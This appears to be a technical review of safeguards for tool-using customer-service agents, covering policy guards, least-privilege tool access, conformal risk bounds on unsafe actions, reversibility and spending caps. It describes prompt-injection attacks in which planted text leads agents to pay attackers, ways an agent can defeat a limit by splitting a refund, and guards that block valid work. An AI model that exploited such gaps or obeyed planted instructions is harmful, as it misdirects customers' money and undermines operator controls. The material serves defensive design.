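A programmer can write each guard by hand. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for this, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user for approval. The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, but Wang, Poskitt and Sun didn't test them in customer service.

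Writing rules by hand is slow, so several groups have a language model draft them for people to review. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules for agents that control household robots. About 96% of what these rules flagged was dangerous, but they missed 29% of the dangers.

IBM's ToolGuard, described in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), automates more of the process. A model first matches each policy statement to the tools it governs and writes examples of requests that comply with it or violate it. The software turns these examples into tests, and a model rewrites the guard until the guard passes them or the attempts run out. With the best model, the guards passed an average of 75% of the separate tests that the researchers wrote by hand, or 82% when people did the matching. Zwerdling and colleagues point out that an expert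 can correct a list of rules more easily than notice that a rule is missing, so reviewers should look hardest for omissions.

Drafted rules can also block too much. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), an open-weights model with 26 billion parameters drafted rules from airline and retail policies. The retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have continued. Simple automatic checks for such faults repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts.

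These checks can't catch a rule that runs correctly but misstates the policy. One telecom policy says to confirm that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Any operator with records of past conversations can run this test before turning on a guard.

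### Violations prevented and valid actions blocked

The developers of these systems report large reductions in violations, usually with little loss of task completion. Each table cell gives the figure without a guard, then with one.

| System and test | Policy violations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of write actions | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of write actions | 52.4% → 50.2% |
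| LeanGuard, three domains | At least 33 calls → none | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| ToolGuard, 22 airline tasks | – | 45.0% → 68.5% |

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because a guard judged by its own rules would look perfect. LeanGuard's zero covers only the rules in the guard. The NOMOS figures also depend on how strictly one reads the rule about customer confirmation. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the unguarded rates drop to 36.8% and 13.6%.

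With the NOMOS guard, the airline agent carried out 116 write actions, compared with 353 without it. The agent still completed at least as many tasks, because a forbidden cancellation or change usually makes the task fail anyway. The guard seems to have blocked few actions by mistake. When the researchers replayed it over the unguarded conversations, all 228 of its airline refusals and 153 of its 159 retail refusals matched their hand-written rules.

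ToolGuard's result is less reassuring because the customer asks for something the policy forbids in all 22 tasks, so a guard that blocked nearly everything could score well. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks with newer agents and compared it with their own system, also called PolicyGuard, in which a second language model reads the conversation and the policy before each write. The table gives pass^4 as a percentage and the share of proposed write actions that ToolGuard blocked.

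| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Writes blocked by ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 58 | 78 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 | 60 | 71% |

ToolGuard made all three agents better at refusing forbidden requests, which agrees with IBM's result. But of the 26 tasks that required an action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 every time without a guard and only 5 with ToolGuard. Kang and colleagues are promoting a rival system, and the guards they tested had no access to the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues describe ToolGuard as having that access, so it might block fewer valid actions in a different set-up.

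The loss in task completion also depends on how many tasks require changing data. In a separate test with attacks, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents no permission to change anything. Malicious requests from the user then succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changing data, completion didn't change. An operator can therefore remove write permission from an agent that only answers questions with little loss of function, but not from one that makes bookings.

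### Giving the agent only the tools it needs

An operator can also block the agent from using most tools. In *Progent* (2025), a model writes rules for each request about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and the software enforces them. According to Yu and colleagues, *Progent* reports that these rules reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion fell by three percentage points. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate to zero.

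Progent's automatic version did less well when Yu and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with their 26-billion-parameter model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. The successful attacks exploited requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't identify the recipient's account, so the generated rules couldn't restrict it. Progent can also update its rules during a task, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool result could cause it to loosen them.

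Role-based access instead uses fixed bundles of tools, such as one for billing and one for fraud. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their system, Skilder, decides at the start of a session which roles the agent may take on. The agent chooses from this short list, and the software rejects calls to tools outside the chosen roles. The researchers work for the company behind Skilder and tested a simulation of its access controls with made-up tool results.

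They compared Skilder with an agent that had every tool from the start, and with a coordinator that passed work to specialist agents. In one scenario, a customer reports a duplicate charge. Signs of fraud then emerge, such as a disposable email address, and the agent must investigate before giving a refund. The table shows this scenario and two others, each with 60 trials spread over six models.

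| Scenario and outcome counted | All tools | Coordinator and specialists | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing query becomes a fraud investigation: passed | 55 | 53 | 53 |
| One message needs both billing and support: passed | 35 | 30 | 38 |
| User without authority demands deletions: agent deletes | 23 | 3 | 0 |

The nearly equal results in the first row show that an agent with role limits can still follow a conversation into a second domain, at least when the user points out the warning signs. They don't show that the designs perform equally well. Even if the trials were independent, 53 passes out of 60 would be compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 94%. The totals also combine models with different results. Ministral 3, the smallest, passed seven of its ten trials with Skilder and nine with each alternative.

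The fraud scenario is also a weak test of safety, because the user never asks for anything forbidden. The deletion scenario is a better test, and the agent with every tool did by far the most damage in it. The coordinator made no deletions once the researchers removed its administrator specialist, so the protection comes from removing tools rather than from anything specific to Skilder.

Role limits made ordinary work harder for some models. Across four simple scenarios, agents passed 198 of 240 trials with Skilder and 229 with all tools available. Almost all the difference came from Ministral 3 and Qwen 3.5, which often failed to request a role correctly.

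A role also doesn't control when the agent uses a tool. In another scenario, company policy required the agent to offer an extension and then a credit before giving a refund. The agent refunded too early in 9 of 30 trials when it had all tools and in 5 of 30 with Skilder. A guard that checked the order of steps reduced both to zero. With this guard, completed trials rose from 20 to 27 with all tools and fell from 25 to 24 with Skilder.

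### What guards miss

A guard checks only the rules that someone has encoded. Of the 40 violations that remained in the NOMOS retail test, 21 were violations of two rules that the guard didn't contain. One of these rules restricts which card or account may receive a refund.

An agent can also obey a limit while defeating its purpose. After the airline's guard blocks the £450 refund, the agent could refund £300 and then £150, and the guard would allow both. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) is about workflows like this, which pass every individual check but still break the policy. The airline can prevent this by applying the £300 limit to the total refunded on a booking, but someone has to anticipate the problem. Stettler and colleagues tested a similar scenario, in which a user demanded a $1,200 refund when the limit was $500, and the agent was supposed to refer the case without paying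 anything. Skilder blocked every refund above $500, but in nine of 60 trials the agent paid out $500 that the user hadn't asked for.

A guard can make the wrong decision if the records it reads are out of date. Even with live records, the bank still needs a version check when it writes a change. The guard's code can also go out of date. If the airline cuts its refund window to 14 days but changes only the policy document, the guard will still allow refunds after 20 days.

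A permitted action may still not be what the user meant. The York customer's train booking for the wrong day would pass any check on dates, payment and identity. One NOMOS rule allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. In 8 of 288 attack runs, planted instructions led the agent to pay someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed.

Guards on tool calls also don't cover what the agent says. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% without it. A guard that only checks proposed calls can't make a passive agent file a dispute or freeze a card. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a checker that follows the whole procedure and prompts the agent to take missing steps. The paper reports an average gain of 20 percentage points in pass^4.

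### Code or a model's judgement?

The best argument for relying on a model is that many rules depend on the conversation. Kang and colleagues found that compliance with 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depended on the conversation or on evidence from earlier tool calls. Suppose an agent proposes the same booking call in many conversations, and the customer has clearly agreed in 80% of them. A guard that receives only the call must either allow the booking in every conversation or block it in every conversation. More elaborate code can't help, because the call doesn't show whether the customer agreed.

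The same limit applies to a model. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard, the agent failed all 104 runs that required an action. PolicyGuard's separate check raised pass^4 by 12 points, compared with 4 points when GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed writes. PolicyGuard's gains are uncertain, since 12 points amounts to only six tasks, but they were positive for all three agents. Jiang and colleagues' ACCORD also has a second agent check each write.

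Code is more dependable than a model when the facts are already in a record. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 write actions and found that its verdicts differed from those of their hand-written rules on 77. In 30 of these, the model was wrong about recorded facts, for example when it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. The rules were wrong in three, and nearly all the rest were disagreements about how to interpret the policy. Code also decides in microseconds, whereas Yu and colleagues' own version of PolicyGuard made conversations take 74% longer on average.

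An operator can move some rules from the model's judgement to code by changing how it collects the facts. For example, the bank's app can show a button that says "Cancel card ending 4471 permanently" and record the press. LeanGuard accepts such a confirmation only once, and only for the exact action shown. But pressing the button doesn't prove that the customer has finished looking for the wallet.

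For a card cancellation, the bank could have a guard check identity, ownership and the confirmation, and have a second model check the conversation for signs that the customer still hopes to find the card. The cancellation should go ahead only if both approve. However, each check will also block some valid cancellations. If the guard wrongly blocks 4% of them and the model independently blocks 10%, together they block 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or about 14%. That rate may be acceptable for cancellations, which staff can complete instead, but it would be too high for freezes.

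## Can the rate of unsafe actions be given a numerical bound?

Guards and second-model checks still let some unsafe actions through, and a bank will want to know how many to expect. A test in which the agent takes no unsafe actions gives a rough upper limit on their rate. A statistical method called conformal risk control sets how confident the agent must be before it acts, so that the average rate of unsafe actions stays below a figure the bank chooses. Both limits hold only if the test cases resemble the real ones.

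### What a clean test shows

Suppose a bank runs n independent test conversations and its reviewers find no unsafe actions. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 conversations with no unsafe action, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a bank that handles a million conversations a year would have 10,000 with an unsafe action. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no unsafe action. A single unsafe action in 300 conversations raises the limit to about 1.6%.

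Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent trials. Running the 97 τ-Banking tasks four times each gives 388 conversations, which would put the limit at about 0.8% if they were independent. But in the pass^k results, agents often passed or failed a task every time, so the 388 conversations may provide little more evidence than 97 independent trials, for a limit of about 3%. Conversations in which the agent changed nothing are also weak evidence about its write actions. If it acted in only 120 of 300 clean conversations, the limit for conversations in which it acts is 3/120, or 2.5%.

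### Setting a confidence threshold

If the test reveals unsafe actions, the bank can have the software give each proposed action a confidence score and carry it out only if the score is above a threshold λ. Otherwise, a member of staff takes over.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing λ. The bank collects n past cases, with one proposed action each, and reviewers label every proposal safe or unsafe. The loss in a case is 1 if the agent would have acted at threshold λ and the action was unsafe, and 0 otherwise. R(λ) is the average loss over the n cases, and α is the rate the bank will accept. The bank picks the lowest λ for which

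(n/(n+1)) · R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

To see why this works, suppose the bank already had the label for the next case. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss is therefore at most α at the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. The bank doesn't have that label, so the rule sets the loss on the next case to 1, the worst possible value, which adds the term 1/(n+1). This can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold can't increase the loss, so the expected loss stays at or below α.

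With n = 500 and α = 0.02, the rule becomes (k + 1)/501 ≤ 0.02, where k is the number of unsafe actions. So k can be at most 9, since 10/501 is 1.996% and 11/501 is 2.196%. The table gives made-up results for four thresholds.

| Threshold λ | Cases in which the agent acts | Unsafe actions | (k + 1)/501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 110 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 160 | 5 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 9 | 2.0% |
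| 0.80 | 260 | 14 | 3.0% |

Of these, the bank would choose 0.85, and staff would handle the other 300 cases.

The loss can also be an amount of money, provided it has a maximum. If a guard caps refunds at £300, the last term becomes 300/(n+1), and the rule limits the average loss in pounds. With 500 cases and an average limit of £2 per case, wrongly paid refunds in those cases could total up to £702.

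### What the bound covers

The 2% bound is a share of all cases, including those in which the agent doesn't act. If the agent acts in 40% of cases, the bound allows up to 0.02/0.40 = 5% of its executed actions to be unsafe. In the table, nine of 200 executed actions were unsafe, or 4.5%.

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. Their formula averages harm over all proposed steps, including those the software holds back. They say that a budget of 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of the agent's autonomous actions on average, but if the software held back half of the proposed steps, 2% of the executed steps could be harmful.

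Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead bounds the error rate among the outputs that the system lets through, which is closer to what a customer would want. This has a minimum cost. Let μ be the share of all proposals that are unsafe and p the share that the software lets through. Even if every proposal it holds back is unsafe, μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), so the software must hold back at least

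(μ − α)/(1 − α).

If 10% of an agent's proposals are unsafe, it would have to leave at least 8% of cases to staff to cut its rate of unsafe actions to 2%. Leaving 8% is enough only if every proposal the software holds back for scoring below the threshold is unsafe.

The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration cases, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp that software missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%.

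A bank calibrates only once, and its sample may happen to contain unusually few unsafe actions. If it fixed its threshold in advance and saw nine unsafe actions in 500 cases, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 3.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, it could allow only four in those 500 cases. A bank that compares several thresholds must also avoid choosing one that did well by luck. Kotte addresses this by starting at the strictest threshold and lowering it until one fails the test.

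### Does an agent's confidence predict its mistakes?

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but with a poor score the agent can rarely act. Suppose 50 of the 500 proposals are unsafe. With a perfect score, the agent could act on all 450 safe proposals within the limit. With a random score, it would reach the limit of nine unsafe actions after acting on fewer than 100 proposals, and about a tenth of its actions would be unsafe.

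The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A random score gives 0.5 and a perfect one 1. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.69 for the agents' stated confidence, and between 0.47 and 0.66 for measures based on the probabilities of the words they wrote. The scores were tested on predicting task failure, which isn't the same as an unsafe action, but the results suggest that a bank would have to set a high threshold and send many cases to staff.

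Agents also tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents attempt 100 tasks, then asked another copy of the same model to inspect each result and estimate its chance of being correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
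| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Rescaling the estimates to match past results almost eliminated GPT's calibration error, the gap between its estimates and its actual success rate. This would help with the ask-or-act rule, which needs an accurate probability, but not with conformal risk control, because the threshold there depends only on the order of the cases, which rescaling doesn't change. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs raised Claude's AUROC to 0.64 and Gemini's to 0.57 but didn't help GPT. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

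Searching may make the problem worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident because they return noisy results. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a prediction based only on the step number, and averages over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared late.

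The chance that a whole task succeeds can't be calculated from accurate confidence in each step alone, because it also depends on how often the steps fail together. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed 90% of the time when their failures always coincide, but only 80% of the time when they never do.

Training can make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent whose calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 when it learned from the final outcomes of household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty distinguishing failing from successful attempts at the same task. This suggests that confidence may help a bank more in deciding which kinds of request to send to staff than in catching occasional errors in requests the agent usually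 handles well.

### Early bounds for generated text

The method of bounding error rates came to retrieval-augmented systems before they commonly took actions. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, calculated upper limits on the risk of text that a model writes with the help of retrieved examples. Their system takes the smaller of two limits. One is the largest b for which

n · h(R, b) ≤ ln(1/δ), with h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

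Here R is the average loss over n calibration cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. When R is zero, the formula reduces to b = 1 − δ^(1/n), the limit for a clean test.

Kang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets, with a knowledge base of over six million documents and δ = 0.1. The calculated bounds stayed above the losses measured on random test samples, often only slightly, and retrieving more examples lowered the bounds. They also proved that retrieval probably lowers the bound, but only for a simplified one-layer model and a retriever that meets certain conditions.

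However, the loss in these tests measured how much a reply's wording differed from a reference answer. A reply that drops the word "not" from a refund rule would score well even though it reverses the rule. The results therefore don't conflict with An, Zhang and Dredze's finding that retrieved text can make unsafe answers more common. To bound the rate of unsafe statements, an operator would need a loss that measures whether each statement was justified.

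CORA applies the same kind of reasoning to actions. It handled 79.8% of 150 harmful phone tasks correctly, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the safeguard. But its harm rate was 4.37%, slightly above AutoGLM's 3.58%. A bound caps the harm rate but doesn't necessarily lower it, so an operator should compare the agent's results with and without the threshold.

### Several actions in one conversation

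Many conversations involve several actions, so the chance that a conversation includes an unsafe action can be much higher than the bound on each action. If a conversation has 20 independent actions, each with a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 18%.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia et al., 2026) demonstrated the problem with 984 recorded AgentDojo conversations from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. One safeguard kept harmful actions, as a share of all executed actions, within a set limit. But in three of the four settings shown, harm occurred in as many conversations as with no safeguard (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%).

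The paper's own method, CARB, treats each conversation as one case. For each candidate threshold, the software replays the conversation up to the first action it would have stopped. The loss is 1 if any harm has occurred by then. The software then chooses a threshold by the same rule as before. Over 200 random splits of the conversations, average harm stayed within the budget in every setting, although individual splits can exceed it. At strict budgets, the software stopped almost every conversation.

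Calibrating by conversation takes more data, because a bank with 500 conversations of eight write actions each has 500 cases instead of 4,000. The replay is accurate only if the guard does nothing until it stops the agent for good. A guard that explains its refusals changes what the agent does next, so the bank would need to record new conversations with that guard running.

The rule's proof also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This requirement can fail when one action depends on another. Suppose a customer wants to change flights and the agent is more confident about cancelling the old booking than about making the new one. A low threshold allows both actions, but a stricter one can allow only the cancellation, leaving the customer without a flight.

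Without the requirement, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever α the bank chose. Angelopoulos and colleagues address this by assigning each threshold the worst loss that it or any stricter threshold would cause. CARB ignores later repairs, so it would count the cancellation as harm even if the agent then booked a new flight. Both remedies make the agent more cautious than it needs to be. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to other losses, but its bound for an arbitrary loss is fairly coarse. The bank could also treat the two bookings as a single action that the software either allows or stops.

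### When real cases differ from the test cases

The bound can fail when conversations in deployment differ from those used for calibration, because it assumes the two are alike. Suppose a travel company calibrates its assistant on 400 single-domain and 100 multi-domain conversations, with a limit of 2%. At the chosen threshold, three of the single-domain and six of the multi-domain conversations contain unsafe actions, an overall rate of 1.8%. If half of real conversations are multi-domain, the expected rate is 0.5 × 0.75% + 0.5 × 6%, or about 3.4%.

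The company can correct for this by giving each calibration case a weight w, equal to the share of its kind in real use divided by its share in the calibration set. Here, single-domain conversations get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and multi-domain ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For a new case with weight w, the rule becomes

(Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + w) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss in calibration case i. For a new multi-domain conversation, the left side is (3 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5 + 2.5)/502.5, or 3.9%, so the company has to raise the threshold.

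To estimate the weights, the company only needs to count each kind of conversation in real use, with no new safety labels. But reweighting works only if every kind appears in the calibration set and is as risky in real use as it was in that set. If the company had tested no multi-domain conversations, for example, reweighting could not account for them. Feng and colleagues weight cases by phone app in this way but cap the weights for stability, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

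Setting a separate threshold for each domain works even if the mix of domains is unknown, and it keeps the average from hiding failures in a small domain. The table shows how many cases each domain needs.

| Limit α | Cases needed if none is unsafe | Cases needed to allow nine unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 199 |
| 2% | 49 | 499 |
| 1% | 99 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,999 |

An assistant with 11 domains would need at least 539 cases, 49 per domain, for a 2% limit in each. With only 49 cases in a domain, the threshold must be high enough to stop every unsafe proposal among them, and a threshold that high may also stop most of the safe ones.

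*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) divides the arguments of tool calls in the same way, because a wrong payment account does more damage than a wrong phrase in an email. In its tests, about 12% of arguments set the target of an action, such as a recipient or an account. A 1% limit on all arguments could therefore allow attackers to change about 8% of the targets. Separate limits kept the rate for targets at or below 0.3% for all six models, though the detection score had access to the attacker's text, which a bank wouldn't have. The method pools rare groups, such as passwords and other credentials, because a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples and the data contained at most 22 credentials per split.

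If the operator can't describe how the cases have changed, the available bounds are weak. C-RAG's bounds stayed informative up to a Hellinger distance of 0.2, where 0 means two distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. Raising the share of multi-domain conversations from 20% to 50%, with no other change, exceeds that, at about 0.23. For tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, all of them difficult ones in which the model's overall error rate was above the target.

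### Updates and unreliable labels

A bound can stop holding even if the customers stay the same. Suppose an airline cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, but the agent still retrieves the old page. Its confidence in refunding a 20-day-old ticket will be just as high as before, so the threshold won't stop the refund. The labels will also be out of date, because reviewers marked such refunds as safe under the old rule. The airline needs to recalibrate after any change to its policies, retriever or model. It can rerun saved customer requests, but reviewers must recheck every label that the change could affect.

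*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a bound for a model that keeps changing. The method was tested on medical questions while the model continued to learn, and it kept the running error rate within the set limit in all 20 runs at each of three limits. But about 28% of the model's answers were wrong, and with limits of 20% and 25% the method never let the model answer. The method also requires a check of the model's answers, which a bank may not have until a customer complains.

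Errors in the labels carry over to the bound. If reviewers catch only 80% of unsafe actions, an upper bound of 2% on the rate of caught actions allows a true rate of up to 2.5%. Language-model judges are cheaper than people, but the judge in OpenAgentSafety missed some real damage. Reviewers also have to judge what the agent had grounds to believe, because if they checked only the final database, they would label a lucky guess as safe.

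The bank also needs labels for the actions it held back. If it labels only the actions that scored above 0.85, it can calculate the effect of a stricter threshold but not of a looser one. The staff who take over could record whether each action the agent proposed would have been safe.

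## How can the damage from a wrong action be limited?

Even if a 2% bound on unsafe actions holds, a travel assistant that handles 1,000 conversations a day could still take 20 unsafe actions in that time. The damage they do depends largely on whether anyone can undo them and on how much the agent can do before somebody notices.

### Which actions are reversible?

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an action can be fully undone only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. If any of these conditions fails, the operator can usually only compensate, which means taking a second action that makes up for the first but leaves some difference behind.

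The table applies this to four common actions. The exact terms vary between companies.

| Action | Time to undo it | Cost of undoing it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a hotel room without paying | Until the hold expires | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Refund a customer | Until the money leaves | Little at first, but later the customer must agree to repay | Loss of the whole refund |
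| Send a message | Seconds, if the service delays delivery | A correction or apology | The recipient knows what it said |
| Close an account | Depends on the bank | Staff time and perhaps a wait | Payments that failed in the meantime |

The tool's name isn't enough to classify an action. An agent can use the same tool to buy refundable and non-refundable tickets, so the software also has to read the fare conditions.

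Many tools take actions that can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use, and of the 203 not labeled read-only, they put 115 in the class that is hardest to undo. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI suggestions, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo and six moved to one that is easier. Part of the disagreement was over how to classify notifications that outsiders might see, but an operator should probably treat its own first estimates as optimistic.

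Undoing an action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made since. Similarly, if a bank corrected a wrong address by restoring yesterday's customer record, it would also erase a new phone number the customer added this morning. It is safer to reverse only the field the agent changed, after checking that nobody has edited it again.

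The software can always delete a mistake from the agent's context, but the mistake's effects on the outside world may be permanent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the outside world and gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts. If the ratio is low, an operator could have a person present from the beginning.

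### Stopping an action before it takes effect

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early design for limiting damage. They argued that people can judge a result more easily than a proposed action, so their software lets the agent act first and gives the user an undo, or limits the possible damage where no undo exists. For a database, the software can keep a change provisional until the user accepts it. Alternatively, a language model writes a reverse operation, and the software tests it on a small copy of the database. The second method lets other users keep working, but the model may write a faulty reversal. Sent email can be recalled only for a short time, so the user can let the agent read messages but not send them. The paper reports no measured results.

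Patil and colleagues also suggest previews, which would let the user see an action's result before it happens. For a payment, an operator could combine several such measures:

1. The agent prepares a draft, which changes nothing outside the conversation.
2. The payment service does a dry run, calculating the fees and the final balance without moving any money.
3. The customer approves the result. If the amount or the recipient then changes, the software discards the approval.
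4. The software waits ten minutes before paying, and the customer can cancel at any time during the wait.

*Cordon* (2026) explains why a delay before acting matters most for messages and calls to outside services. Software can undo a change to its own files, but the sender can't control a message once it has left. A delay helps only if someone reviews the action during it, and sometimes it does harm. For example, a bank should freeze a lost card at once, because a thief could use the card during a ten-minute delay.

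### Limiting the loss in one day

A cap limits losses even if nobody knows the agent's error rate. Suppose an airline lets its agent pay out at most £300 per refund and £10,000 per day. If 1% of an ordinary day's £8,000 in refunds is wrong, the airline loses £80. If a faulty update makes every refund wrong, it loses at most £10,000 that day. The worst case is

maximum loss = daily cap × number of days before someone notices.

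Unlike a conformal bound, this limit doesn't require the test conversations to resemble the real ones.

If a £10,000 daily cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent can pay out the full amount just before and again just after, so a rolling 24-hour limit is safer. The software must also set money aside before each payment, because otherwise two conversations could both spend the same remaining £300.

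The cap will sometimes stop customers who are owed a refund. Suppose legitimate refunds arrive independently, at an average of 100 per day, and each averages £80 with a standard deviation of £60. The daily total then has a mean of £8,000 and a standard deviation of √(100 × (80² + 60²)) = £1,000. With a normal approximation, legitimate refunds alone would exceed different caps about this often:

| Daily cap | Days per year over the cap |
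|---|---|
| £8,000 | 183 |
| £9,000 | 58 |
| £10,000 | 8 |
| £11,000 | Less than 1 |

Raising the cap from £9,000 to £10,000 adds £1,000 to the worst daily loss and spares customers a delay on about 50 days a year. But refunds don't arrive independently. If a storm grounds flights and 400 customers claim £80 each, the £10,000 cap covers only 125 of them. Staff would need about 46 hours to handle the other 275, at ten minutes each. The airline could let a manager raise the cap on such days, after checking that the storm explains the claims.

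A fraudster could also use up the cap in the morning and leave nothing for anyone else. With a further limit of £300 per customer per day, the fraudster would need 34 accounts to do this. The operator can also cap the daily number of actions like account closures, but that doesn't limit the harm one wrong closure does to the customer.

### A paid flight and no hotel

Suppose a customer asks a travel assistant to arrange a work trip to Lisbon. The assistant pays £240 for a flight, books a £35 airport transfer and emails the arrival time to the customer's colleague. Then the hotel rejects the booking because it has sold its last room.

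Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, handle such failures with the saga pattern, which database researchers introduced in 1987. The software pairs each step T with a compensating step C. If step j fails, it runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

In Lisbon's case, the agent would correct the email, cancel the transfer and then cancel the flight:

| Completed step | Compensation | Loss |
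|---|---|---|
| Email to colleague | Send a correction | The colleague may already have changed plans |
| Airport transfer, £35 | Cancel free of charge | None |
| Flight, £240 | Cancel for a £60 fee | £60, and a wait for the other £180 |

Only the transfer can be fully reversed. Cancelling everything may not be the best response. If another hotel costs £25 more, the customer would probably rather pay that than lose £60 and the trip. The agent should ask the customer before switching, because they agreed to a particular hotel.

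A different order would have avoided the loss. If the agent first books a hotel with free cancellation and then can't get a flight, it can cancel the hotel without paying. In Chang and Geng's example, the agent books the flight first because the hotel dates depend on it, but if the airline allows it, the agent could settle the dates by holding a fare without paying. In general, the agent should leave the step that is most expensive to undo until last, and send messages about the trip only after everything is confirmed.

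In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared their system with four language models on planning puzzles that involved no real bookings. In one puzzle, about driving guests to a wedding, a traffic alert arrives at 1 pm, when the driver has already reached the airport. DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which he had not yet left. An agent that loses track of a completed step in this way can't be relied on to reverse it, so ordinary software should record the completed steps.

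### Tests of automatic recovery

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each tool call before it runs, then marks it completed or failed. After a failure, the software retries the call if the problem looks temporary, looks for an alternative tool, and as a last resort reverses the completed steps.

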